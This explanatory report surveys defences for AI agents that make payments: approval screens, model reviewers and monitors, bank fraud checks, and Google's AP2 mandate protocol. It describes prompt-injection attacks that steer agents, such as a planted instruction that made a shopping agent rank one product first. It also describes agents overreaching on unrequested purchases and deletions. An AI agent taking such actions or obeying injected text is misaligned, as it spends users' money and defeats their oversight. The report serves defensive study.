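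The researchers divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for 960 decisions in all.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact values in the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
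| The values, the user's original instruction and a log of events in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. The log held the same facts as the consequence screen, so it is the fair comparison. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence screen than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

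The consequence screen repeats the user's original instruction word for word and shows the exact action that will run. It also shows in one place the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps. Each claim links to the events behind it so that the reviewer can check it, and the screen has to mark missing evidence as missing.

For the caterer's invoice, such a screen would show the clerk's request word for word, along with the payee, the full account number and the amount, on a display the agent can't reach. It would then show the consequence, perhaps as "This payment would send $4,200 to an account the company has never paid. The number came from an email attachment, and nobody has confirmed it." The second sentence of that warning is probably the most useful thing on the screen, because without it an unchecked payment can look the same as a checked one.

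A summary like this can also mislead people if it is wrong. Hossain and colleagues generate theirs with monitoring software that records which files and messages each new file came from. In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations and raised 5 false alerts on 120 harmless actions. When it could block actions without a person involved, one agent's unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs. The agent also completed slightly fewer harmless tasks, 100 instead of 104 out of 120. The researchers therefore suggest letting software refuse actions it can clearly judge unsafe, and asking people only about the uncertain cases.

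Better screens also lead people to refuse more legitimate requests, which matters more when unsafe requests are rare. At the study's rates, if 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe, the consequence screen would stop about 3 more unsafe requests than the plain prompt and refuse about 58 more legitimate ones. That might be intolerable for a coding agent, but it is a good trade for new supplier accounts, because a wrongly refused payment means somebody has to make a phone call, while a wrongly approved one may cost thousands of dollars. The analysis wasn't preregistered, though, and people who almost never see an unsafe request may catch a smaller share of them than these volunteers did.

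### Approving what a model has flagged

A company could have a model screen every action and pass the doubtful ones to a person. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as adding $12 of travel insurance or reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond those tasks. The assistant overreached without an attacker's involvement.

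| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model screens, and a person decides on what it flags | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person's own standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The screening model flagged all seven overreaching actions, along with three of the 11 necessary ones. People then approved 142 of the 308 overreaching actions it had passed to them, or 46%. If the software had refused everything the model flagged, it would have blocked all the overreaching actions, but also the three necessary ones.

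One likely reason people overruled the model so often is that it didn't explain its objections. It could only answer "allow" or "escalate", and the prompt then described the action in the same neutral words that the other groups saw. People who knew why the model objected might have refused more often, but the study didn't test this.

The standing rules did worst because most of them left the decision for later. People chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Under these rules, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, 133 of them because the person said yes when asked. For payments, a clerk who sets the rule "never pay an account that isn't in the supplier file" has made the decision in advance, while one who sets "ask me about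 new accounts" still has to make it later, when busy with something else.

Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Depending on the group, 84% to 100% of people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many of them were probably glad it offered. The 46% therefore measures how often people accepted help they hadn't asked for, and the approval rate for a disguised theft could be higher or lower.

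### Watching an agent at work

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied people overseeing an agent on web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for example with boxes ticked in advance or important terms buried in small print. The 22 participants each did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, doing eight others. They could let the recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing. Participants avoided the manipulation more often when overseeing the agent than when working alone in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in 4 and less often in 2.

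Earlier, the researchers had run Operator without an overseer. It avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and paused to ask the user in the other five. The overseers later did worst on those five, avoiding the manipulation between 25% and 82% of the time, depending on the task, compared with at least 90% in every other task. Only about 11 people oversaw each task, so the individual percentages are rough. Still, as in Yan's study, the automatic part of the system stopped at the right places, and people often let the action continue.

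Overseers also tended to check only the parts of the site the agent was using. Several examined only the product it had selected or the tab it had opened, and missed manipulation elsewhere on the site. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. A clerk who sees only a draft payment may likewise never open the supplier file, so the screen should show the supplier's existing account next to the new one.

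In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured whether people notice that an attacker has taken over their agent. Each of the 303 participants used agents for three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or comparing travel options. The researchers had compromised the agent in every task. Afterwards they asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

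When participants got only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something was wrong. The share was 20.0% with a reminder next to every answer, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work and required an acknowledgment. Fewer could say what was wrong, from 2.7% with the general warning to 17.2% with the alert. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the comparison between warnings is less reliable than the finding that most people noticed nothing. Nobody asked the participants to allow or refuse a specific harmful action, so the results don't measure how often people would approve one.

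The alert helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. In a web search task, it raised the share who noticed from 9.8% to 50%. In a travel task, where the compromised agent had inflated one company's price, the share rose only from 7.9% to 15%. This suggests that an alert would work well when an account number differs from the one in the supplier file, because the clerk can easily compare the two. It would help much less with a supplier the company has never paid, since there is no earlier number to check against.

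In this study, technical professionals noticed the attack slightly less often than other participants, including in tasks that involved code. Some participants who missed the attack took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them. Li, Dai and colleagues didn't test finance professionals on payments, and an experienced clerk may be better at recognising a suspicious invoice than a programmer is at recognising a compromised coding agent.

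### How far the results apply to payments

Some differences between payment approvals and these tasks favour the clerk. A coding agent may ask for permission dozens of times a day, while the company makes only 10 payments a month to new accounts. Reviewing them at 33 seconds each, the median time with the consequence screen, would take less than six minutes a month. The clerk could easily spend 20 minutes on each account instead. She would be much more likely to suffer the fatigue that Anthropic measured if the company made her approve all 500 payments. That would take more than four and a half hours at the same speed, and the 10 risky payments would be mixed in with 490 routine ones.

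People may also be more careful with money. Tang and colleagues found that participants almost always checked the agent's work when it explicitly asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order. They were also reluctant to let it spend, and one explained, "it's my money". But a clerk spends her employer's money, and Yan's results are less encouraging. Among people asked to approve every action, about a third allowed the travel insurance, and similar shares allowed a $25 airport lounge pass and the permanent deletion of an old timesheet. The sums were small and imaginary, so people might well check a real payment of $4,200 more carefully.

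On the other hand, forged invoices are rare. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, but a clerk might see one forgery among the year's 120 new accounts, or none for several years. By the time one arrives, she may have approved hundreds of genuine accounts in a row. Spreading the approvals over months should prevent the fatigue of a long session, but she may still come to expect every request to be genuine.

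The most important difference is that a reviewer can usually see that a command is dangerous by reading it, as with a command to delete a database, whereas a bank account number doesn't show who owns the account. The automatic reviewer's 89% is therefore very weak evidence of how it would perform on forged invoices.

A reviewer could still catch forgeries that leave traces, such as an amount far above the supplier's usual one, an odd sender address or a sudden demand for quick payment, and could also notice a second invoice for goods the company has already paid for. A model is probably better at this than a tired person, because it can compare every invoice with years of past ones. But a thief who knows the supplier's habits can avoid most of these traces, so finding none doesn't show that an account is genuine.

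Anthropic doesn't claim that its results settle such cases. It says that auto mode isn't a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice assumes that careful reviewers do much better than the 1,053 testers did, which the study didn't measure. The experiment therefore gives a company good reason to distrust approvals that people give routinely, but it does little to justify letting a model approve payments to new accounts.

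### When a second reviewer helps

Using both a person and a model as reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of forged invoices. If their errors are independent, both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If both miss the same 20%, the second reviewer catches nothing the first one missed. A thief makes shared mistakes more likely by choosing convincing forgeries, since a forgery that convinces one reviewer will often convince another.

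Anthropic's experiment allows a rough check of this. The automatic reviewer blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people blocked 6 that it allowed. Together with the totals, this gives the following counts:

| | Automatic reviewer blocked | Automatic reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

Human reviewers and the automatic reviewer both missed the same 110 commands, or 10.4%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 100, or 9.5%. The difference is small because people caught so few commands overall. People blocked 15% of the commands that the automatic reviewer also blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that got past the model were also harder for people to recognise. If either a person or the automatic reviewer could block a command, 110 would have been missed, compared with 116 for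 the automatic reviewer alone and 910 for people alone.

Two models can share weaknesses too, especially if one developer trained both on similar data, so a company can choose a reviewer from a different developer than the agent's. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a comparison of automatic approvers for coding agents, ran Claude Code's auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewing model, so mixing developers is at least technically possible. Mixing may help with an injection that works on only one of the models, but it can't help with a good forgery, because both models would read the same false invoice.

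It matters more that the agent can't influence what the reviewer reads. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 language models as approvers. They caught 30% of attacks when the agent wrote the description of the action and 98% when trusted software wrote it, although they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its reviewer for the same reason. If a clerk and a second model both check an invoice by reading the agent's summary, a thief who controls the agent controls the information both reviewers rely on.

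Reviewers can also influence each other. A clerk who knows that a model has already screened the payments may look less carefully, and a manager who sees the clerk's approval may simply approve them too. In Yan's study, people approved 46% of the overreaching actions when a model had screened the actions first and 40% when they handled every approval themselves. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that screening made people more careful. Each reviewer should decide before learning what the other decided, so that their judgments stay separate.

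The two checks on a new supplier account need different facts, not just different reviewers. One check can compare the draft payment with the invoice, which catches an account number that an injection has changed. The other has to be independent verification, such as a phone call to the supplier. To help ensure that the clerk makes the call, the approval screen could leave the account number blank and require the clerk to type in the number the supplier reads out. Software could then compare that number with the draft and refuse the payment if they differ, even if the clerk hasn't noticed anything wrong.

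## Evidence from payment fraud on independent verification

Thieves were tricking companies into paying the wrong account long before AI agents handled payments. Companies can't stop paying suppliers, so they have had to put checks around staff who can be deceived, and banks, police and regulators have counted the money that thieves still stole. We can't tell from these records how much each check helps, because nobody assigned the checks at random and several changed at about the same time. But the records do cover real thieves who have had years to adapt.

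### Losses through deceived staff

In invoice fraud, a thief tricks someone who means to pay a genuine supplier into sending the money to the thief's account. Typically the thief poses as the supplier and announces new bank details. He may have broken into the supplier's email to make the message convincing. Business email compromise is a broader category, in which a thief takes over or imitates a business email account to steal money. It includes CEO fraud, where a message that seems to come from the boss demands an urgent payment.

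Victims reported $3 billion in losses from business email compromise to the FBI in 2025, second only to investment fraud at $8.6 billion. They sent most of the money by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop. The website TrendFlows, citing the law firm McDonald Hopkins, gives 24,768 complaints, up from 21,442 the year before. The average loss was about $123,000 per complaint. Cases with confirmed AI use made up about 1% of the losses, though victims often can't tell whether a thief used AI.

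British losses are smaller and have been falling. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, reports that business customers lost £28.0 million to invoice and mandate scams in 2025, in 1,217 cases, or about £23,000 a case. In 2020 they lost £43.6 million in 1,818 cases, or about £24,000 a case. The number of cases fell by a third, but the average loss was nearly as large. CEO fraud cost another £5.6 million across 197 cases.

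The trends in the two countries aren't comparable, so the difference between them doesn't show that British checks caused it. The FBI adds up victims' complaints about a wide range of email frauds, while UK Finance adds up narrower categories of fraud that banks have confirmed. UK Finance also leaves out failed attempts. If a clerk makes a phone call and then cancels a payment, the case isn't counted, so nobody can use the figures to work out how often phone calls stop fraud.

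### Calling the supplier

The simplest check is for a clerk to phone the supplier on a number the company already has on file, ask for its bank details, and compare them with the account on the invoice. The call helps only if it is independent, meaning that it uses information the attacker did not supply and could not have changed. Calling the number printed on the invoice is not independent, because a thief who can put a false account number on an invoice can also put his own phone number there. Replying to the email also fails if he controls the mailbox.

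Calling the phone number on file can still fail if a thief has already changed that number. The thief could write in to say that the supplier has a new phone number, wait a month, and then send new bank details. The company therefore has to treat a change of phone number as carefully as a change of bank details, and confirm it by calling the old number.

Some of the company's 10 new accounts each month belong to suppliers it already knows, and it should have a phone number on file for those, but it has none for the caterer. The employee who ordered the food may have one from before the invoice arrived. Otherwise the clerk can look for one in a public source. The UK Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* gives similar advice to people who get a call from someone claiming to be their bank. A number from a web search is less reliable than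 one from a signed contract, because a thief can build a website for a small firm that has no site of its own.

An incoming call proves very little about who is calling. In France, phone companies began authenticating callers' numbers, which made it much harder for fraudsters to display a bank's number as their own. According to the Banque de France (2026), the fraudsters switched to ordinary mobile numbers and messaging-app calls. Losses to manipulation, where the thief talks the victim into making the payment, rose 37% to €245 million in the first half of 2025.

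A video call doesn't verify a payment request if the thief arranges the call. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to thieves who had faked the chief financial officer and other colleagues in a video meeting. The employee had suspected the first message, but the meeting, which the same thieves had arranged, removed the doubt.

Even an independent call can't reveal that the supplier is dishonest or that the person who answers is working with the thief. But it can expose ordinary invoice fraud. UK Finance defines the victims of this scam as trying to pay a legitimate payee, who could have told them the account was wrong. So in nearly all of the 1,217 business cases, either nobody asked the real supplier before paying or the question reached the wrong person. That is consistent with phone calls working very well and staff often skipping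 them, but the figures don't show how many victims made a call.

If an agent handles the invoices, ordinary software should look up the phone number in the supplier file, because a tricked agent could take the number from a fraudulent invoice. The clerk who calls should record the supplier's answer herself, where the agent can't change it.

### Two approvers and one display

Many companies separate duties by requiring two people to approve each payment. Both people judge the same draft payment, so the second approval can stop a careless or dishonest employee from paying alone. It should also make CEO fraud harder, since the second person may not have received the message supposedly sent by the boss and may ask why the payment can't wait. British losses to CEO fraud fell from £11.9 million in 2024 to £5.6 million in 2025, but UK Finance doesn't report how many people approved each payment,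 so it's unclear whether second approvals contributed to the fall.

Two approvers can still miss any fact that neither has checked. The most expensive example is the theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025. Bybit kept some of its customers' money in a digital wallet that required several authorised people to sign each transaction. They viewed what they were signing on a web page run by an outside company, Safe.

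Attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and changed the code behind that page. The signers saw a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets and approved it. But the instruction they signed gave control of the wallet to the attackers, who took about $1.5 billion. US authorities attributed the theft to North Korea.

Every signature was genuine, and the signers were different people with different keys. But they all relied on the same corrupted display, so adding more signers who read the same page would not have helped. The separate devices that held their keys could have provided a second view, but didn't show the instruction in a form that a person could readily check.

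An independent display would have needed its own software, running on a computer that Safe's page couldn't affect, to translate the instruction into plain words before anyone signed. A fixed rule allowing only ordinary transfers to Bybit's own wallets could also have worked. It would have refused the real instruction, which was not an ordinary transfer, regardless of what the page displayed.

Two clerks who open the same altered PDF can both be misled, much as Bybit's signers were. The second clerk would do better to phone the caterer to check.

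### Matching the name to the account

A bank can check the name on somebody else's account, which a clerk usually can't. Under the UK's Confirmation of Payee, the payer enters a name along with the account details, and the payer's bank asks the receiving bank whether they match. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) explains that the regulator ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce the check, and that most of their accounts had it by July 2020.

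The name check is only partly independent. The receiving bank supplies the account holder's name, which the thief can't edit. But if the clerk copies the payee's name from a forged invoice, the thief has chosen both the name and the account and can easily make them match. The payee's name has to come from the company's own purchase order or contract.

A determined thief can get past a check of the account holder's name. According to US prosecutors, a Lithuanian man, Evaldas Rimasauskas, registered a company in Latvia with the same name as an Asian hardware maker. He opened bank accounts in that name, which would have passed a name check, and collected more than $120 million from two American technology companies that did business with the real hardware maker.

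The regulator also found fraudsters getting around the check in simpler ways. Some persuaded victims to ignore a "no match" warning, for example by saying the account was too new to show up properly. Others used the accounts of money mules, people who let criminals move stolen money through their accounts, and gave the victim the mule's real name.

The check also ran only when somebody set up a payee or changed its details, so a victim who had accepted a false account saw no warning on later payments. The 1,217 business invoice scams of 2025 involved 2,092 payments, so some victims paid the false account more than once. An accounts-payable agent would face the same problem, because once a thief's account is in the supplier file, the next payment to it is one of the 490 routine ones.

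Did the check reduce fraud? Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) estimates its effect on the scams it could plausibly stop, including invoice scams and CEO fraud. The estimates compare scams received by firms that had the check with scams received by firms that didn't, starting from the third quarter of 2020:

| Period ending | Change in value | Change in number |
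|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2021 | −10% | −35% |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 | −17% | −43% |
| First quarter of 2022 | −16% | −21% |
| Second quarter of 2022 | No discernible effect | No discernible effect |

The early gains may be partly an illusion, because thieves were moving to firms without the check. Suppose 100 scams a month go to firms with the check and 100 to firms without it. If thieves move 10 scams from the first group to the second, the counts become 90 and 110. Firms with the check now receive 18% fewer scams than the others, but the total is still 200. The regulator found movement of this kind. By 2022, firms without the check handled less than 5% of the value of Faster Payments, the main UK system for quick transfers, but received 15–20% of the value of these scams.

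The value of payments that people sent to the wrong account by mistake fell 35% in the first full year of checks. Thieves look for ways around a new check, but people who mistype an account number don't, so a test that used only honest errors would have overstated how well the check worked against fraud.

The regulator responded by ordering about 400 more firms to introduce the check, which now covers more than 99% of Faster Payments. UK Finance divides fraud in which the victim authorises the payment into malicious redirection, where the money goes to someone other than the intended payee, and malicious payee fraud, where the intended payee is a fraudster.

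| Losses, all customers | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice and mandate scams | £68.8 million | £41.3 million |
| All malicious redirection | £220 million | £139 million |
| All malicious payee fraud | £201 million | £437 million |

This is the pattern to expect if name checks work and thieves turn to frauds the checks can't catch. It isn't proof, because investment scams on social media would probably have grown anyway, and victims may report them years late. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports that new refund rules also reduced losses from October 2024. Those rules cover individuals, charities and the smallest businesses, so they probably explain less of the drop in business losses to invoice scams, from £35.0 million in 2023 to £28.0 million in 2025.

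Companies also deal with malicious payees. Losses on business accounts from purchase scams, where the goods never arrive, rose from £6.5 million in 2020 to £11.3 million in 2025. Neither a name check nor a call to the seller would stop these scams, because the seller owns the account. A better defence is to match the payment to a delivery, as the purchase-order rule for the 490 known invoices can do.

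### The European version

Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check, Verification of Payee, before a customer authorises a transfer. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) lists four possible results: match, close match, no match, and verification not possible. If the result is a close match, the payer sees the account holder's name.

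Many of the warnings must be false alarms. Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* reports that 80% of the 180 million checks made in France in the first month produced a match or a partial match. That leaves about 36 million without either, far more than the number of frauds. Honest payments can fail the check because companies trade under names that differ from their legal ones and people type nicknames. The bank also found little effect on the number of transfers, so most payers who got a warning probably corrected the name or paid anyway.

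If the same rate applied to the company's 120 new accounts a year, about 24 would fail to match. A clerk could easily phone 24 suppliers, but she may come to treat the warnings as spelling problems, and a thief would then need only a plausible story about a trading name. The EU rules also let businesses opt out of the check when they submit payments in batches, as many do to pay invoices. A company that wanted the protection for an agent would have to leave the check on.

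Good evidence on European fraud losses is still scarce. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports 57.4 million checks by the end of February 2026. In a survey, 68% of people in Latvia had noticed the check, and half of those said such services had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. Those answers mix typing errors with fraud, and people can't always tell which one they avoided.

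A much stronger claim concerns the Netherlands, which had a name check years earlier. RegTech Analyst's *Verification of Payee* repeats a claim by the software company Tietoevry Banking that the Dutch check reduced fraud by 81% and misdirected payments by 67%. Tietoevry was urging banks to adopt such checks, and the article doesn't explain how the reductions were measured. Near-complete coverage could explain why a country did better than the UK at first, since it leaves thieves fewer banks to move to. But the British experience is a reason to ask what happened to other kinds of fraud, and whether the reduction lasted.

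By the end of 2025, the check had been running in France for less than three months, so that year's fraud figures can't show much about it. Banque de France's September press release, *À l'occasion de son dixième anniversaire, l'Observatoire salue la maîtrise globale* (2026), still calls for action against fraud by manipulation.

### Tying a confirmation to one payment

Since September 2019, EU rules have also required "dynamic linking" for most online payments. The bank must show the customer the amount and the payee, and the code that confirms the payment must work only for that amount and that payee. A thief who intercepts a confirmation for $4,200 to the caterer can't use it to send $42,000 to himself. A clerk's signature on the exact values in pay(N, 4200) works the same way.

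Dynamic linking checks that the payment the bank is about to make matches the one the customer confirmed. It can't detect that the customer chose the wrong payee.

European figures fit this description, although they cover strong customer authentication as a whole, which also requires customers to prove their identity in two ways. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) finds that authentication still works against the older frauds it was meant to stop, especially on cards, but that manipulation of payers is growing. Manipulation was the main type of bank transfer fraud in nearly every country that reported data, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). In most fraudulent card payments, the thief placed the order himself using stolen details.

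According to Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit 2.5bn* (2025), fraud rates can be higher for transfers with strong authentication than for those without it. The likely reason is that banks apply strong authentication more consistently to large or risky payments, so the comparison doesn't show that authentication causes fraud. Comparing an agent's checked and unchecked payments would be misleading in the same way if its riskiest payments all went to a person for approval.

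UK Finance reports that card thieves in Britain now get around one-time passcodes by talking victims into revealing them. The thieves use a code either for a single purchase or to register the victim's card in a digital wallet on a phone. Registering a card isn't a payment, so the code can't be tied to an amount or payee, but registration lets the thief make payments later. Adding an account to a company's supplier file is a similar step, so a thief will target the file if anyone can edit it, even when a clerk must confirm the exact details of every payment.

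The codes still seem to have limited the damage from each fraud. The average loss per remote card purchase fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, which UK Finance attributes partly to the extra authentication. But the number of these frauds more than doubled over the same period, offsetting the smaller average loss.

Batch payments weaken the protection for companies. The EU rules allow one code for a whole batch, tied to the total amount and the list of payees. A clerk who confirms 500 payments with one code has been shown every payee, but she is unlikely to notice one false account among them. If 10 of the payments go to new accounts, the company can avoid this problem by sending those 10 separately.

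### When the payer is an agent

A bank receives the same instruction whether a deceived clerk or a deceived model wrote it, so the same test of independence applies to agents. Thieves will probably adapt to an agent's checks as they did to the banks', by looking for what the checks don't cover.

An agent's payments are easier to protect than a person's in one respect. Fraudsters often beat Confirmation of Payee by persuading a person to ignore a correct warning. A company can have its payment program refuse every new account that fails the check, which leaves the fraudster nobody to persuade at that step. He would have to persuade the clerk who handles the refusals, and she can check his story by calling the supplier.

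Clerks' losses, however, are a poor guide to an agent's losses, partly because an agent acts faster. If a clerk pays suppliers every Friday, a few days usually pass between the request and the payment, during which the real supplier might ring about something else or a colleague might question the new account. An agent can open an email and send the money within a minute, and transfers are also faster than they used to be. In France, instant transfers doubled in value between 2024 and 2025 and now make up 17% of all transfers, according to OSMP (2026), the country's payment-security observatory. A company can restore the delay by having software hold the first payment to any new account for several days.

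The number of attacks could also change. A thief may have to break into a mailbox, learn how two companies deal with each other and answer awkward questions to deceive a clerk. The number of British cases, 1,217, therefore depended on both how much of this work thieves could do and how good the defences were. An attacker targeting models can send the same hostile text to another thousand companies with almost no extra work.

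Clerks at different companies also make mistakes independently, which keeps total yearly losses fairly steady. From 2021 to 2025, British businesses lost between £28.0 million and £36.8 million a year to invoice scams. Companies that use the same AI model could all be deceived at once, so several years of low losses would be poor evidence about the next year.

The clerk's knowledge of her suppliers may be the hardest thing to replace. After five years of dealing with the stationer, she might notice that an email doesn't sound like him, or remember that he rang on Tuesday and didn't mention changing banks. An agent can compare the invoice with hundreds of earlier ones, but it has no record of Tuesday's conversation. Fraud statistics leave out failed attempts, so they don't show how many thefts this kind of suspicion prevents. A company that gives the work to an agent should therefore expect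 to need the phone call more often than its own fraud history suggests, even for suppliers it has paid for years.

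## Agent payment systems in use and the attacks recorded on them

A bank that receives a payment instruction can't tell whether the payer wanted the payment or a thief tricked the payer's agent into making it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, addresses this by sending signed evidence of the payer's approval with the payment. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. Working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passwordless login standards, are now turning it into a standard.

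AP2 is for shopping agents, which face much the same danger as an accounts-payable agent because they read product pages and messages that strangers wrote. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, so it treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker. Protection has to come from signatures and ordinary software.

### Buying with the user present

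AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles, and one company can play several of them:

- The shopping agent finds the goods and puts the order together.
- The merchant sells them.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's means of payment and releases a token that can pay for a particular order.
- The merchant's payment processor collects the money.
- The trusted surface is the screen on which the user reads and approves the purchase.

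A language model may run any of these except the trusted surface. Even when a model handles the conversation, ordinary software must do the checking.

The user's approval consists of two mandates, digitally signed records of what the agent may do. The Checkout Mandate contains the order and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate contains the payee, the amount and the means of payment, and goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network. Each mandate also contains a hash of the order, a short code that changes if anyone alters it.

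In the documentation's sample data, an agent buys a pair of gold sneakers for $199. With the user present, that purchase would work as follows:

1. The agent chooses the sneakers and asks the merchant for an order.
2. The merchant signs the order, which lists the item and the total.
3. The agent fills in both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
4. The trusted surface shows them to the user, asks for confirmation, such as a fingerprint, and signs them.
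5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks the signature and issues the payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which checks that the order is the one it signed.
7. The processor checks that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment. The merchant and the processor then return signed receipts.

If a tricked agent raises the price after step 4, the mandates no longer match the order and the purchase fails. A thief who steals the Payment Mandate can't use it for another order either. Dynamic linking gives European bank customers the same protection.

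How much the signature proves depends on whose key made it. In one arrangement, the key belongs to a credential that a bank or another issuer gave the user. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs for the user, so the signature shows only that the company's software recorded an approval. Each merchant decides whether to trust that company.

The trusted surface can also be in the same app as the shopping agent, as long as no language model runs it. This protects against a tricked model, but less well against someone who has broken into the app. A separate device with its own display would guard against the kind of false page that fooled Bybit's signers.

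### Buying with the user absent

Some purchases can only be made after the user has left. In one of AP2's examples, a user wants to buy a pair of shoes as soon as the price drops below $100. Because the final order doesn't exist yet, the user signs "open" mandates that set limits on it. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs the final, "closed" mandates with its own key. The open mandates name that key, so nobody else can use them. The merchant and the payment companies receive both versions and check that the purchase is within the user's limits.

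An open Checkout Mandate can limit the merchants, items and quantities. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits for a Payment Mandate, including the payee, payment method, amount, number of repeat payments and total budget.

| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The final order and payment | Limits on the order and payment |
| Who signs the final mandates | The trusted surface, for the user | The agent, with its own key |
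| Who checks them | The merchant and the payment companies | The same parties, who also compare them with the user's limits |
| What a tricked agent cannot do | Change the purchase after approval | Exceed the limits, if every party checks them |
| What a tricked agent can still do | Propose a bad purchase | Make any purchase within the limits |

In the sneaker sample, the open mandates allow one pair of one model, from one merchant, for at most $200, and they expire after an hour. A tricked agent could therefore pay at most $1 more than the sneakers' price.

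In another of the documentation's examples, a user asks for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. None of the limits can express "near the main stage", so the user would have to list acceptable tickets in advance or leave the choice to the agent. A tricked agent could then spend the whole $1,000 on bad seats without exceeding any limit. A merchant that isn't sure it can meet the request can bring the user back to confirm, but a dishonest merchant would skip this step.

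Relying on the merchant to check the items against the user's list causes a further problem. The payment companies check the amount and the payee but don't normally see the items, because AP2 keeps shopping details from them for privacy. If the merchant tricked the agent into accepting a $199 pair of socks, it could ignore the user's list and the payment would still go through. The signed order would help the user in a later dispute. To stop the payment, the company that runs the agent could have ordinary software check every order before the agent's key signs it. AP2 suggests this as one way to manage the key.

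A tricked agent might also use one open mandate for two purchases. AP2 forbids this unless the first attempt has been refused, but the rule mostly binds the shopping agent, which the attacker may control. The documentation allows payment companies to reject overlapping mandates but doesn't require it. A company that relies on this limit should check whether its credential provider rejects them.

The documentation defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition uses 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one program wrote a $100.50 limit as 10050 cents and another read that number as dollars, the agent could spend $10,050.

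### What the design could do for invoices

AP2's first version supports cards and similar methods, and bank transfers are only planned, so it isn't yet an obvious choice for paying invoices. But its limits would suit the 490 routine payments well. The company could sign an open mandate that lists its 200 verified suppliers, allows up to $20,000 a payment and sets a monthly budget. The mandate would make the same checks as the company's per-call check, and a payment company outside the agent's reach could also enforce it.

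The merchant's signature could help with some of the 10 payments to new accounts. Suppose the stationer has been signing its bills for years and now announces a new bank account. A thief who has broken into the stationer's email can write a convincing letter, but he can't sign it without the stationer's key. The company could therefore accept a signed change with much more confidence, perhaps with a phone call for large sums.

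The caterer has no such history. A signature would show that whoever sent the invoice holds a certain key, but somebody would still have to confirm that the key is the caterer's, just as they would have to confirm the bank account. A company would have to confirm the key only once for each supplier that keeps its key safe.

### Steering the agent before anything is signed

A valid signature proves that the user approved a purchase or a set of limits, but not that the agent chose the purchase for the user's benefit. In *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta built a shopping agent on the protocol's earlier version, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes.

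In ten trials with ordinary product pages, the agent ranked suitable shoes first. The researchers then planted an instruction in one product's description, and the agent put that product first in all ten trials, though with so few trials the true rate could be as low as about 69% (at 95% confidence). All the mandates were valid, even though in six trials the choice clearly went against something the user wanted, such as a particular brand.

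Debi and colleagues counted rankings, not completed purchases. Users were present and had to approve the shoes, so some would have noticed. The model is also fairly old, and newer models resist such instructions better.

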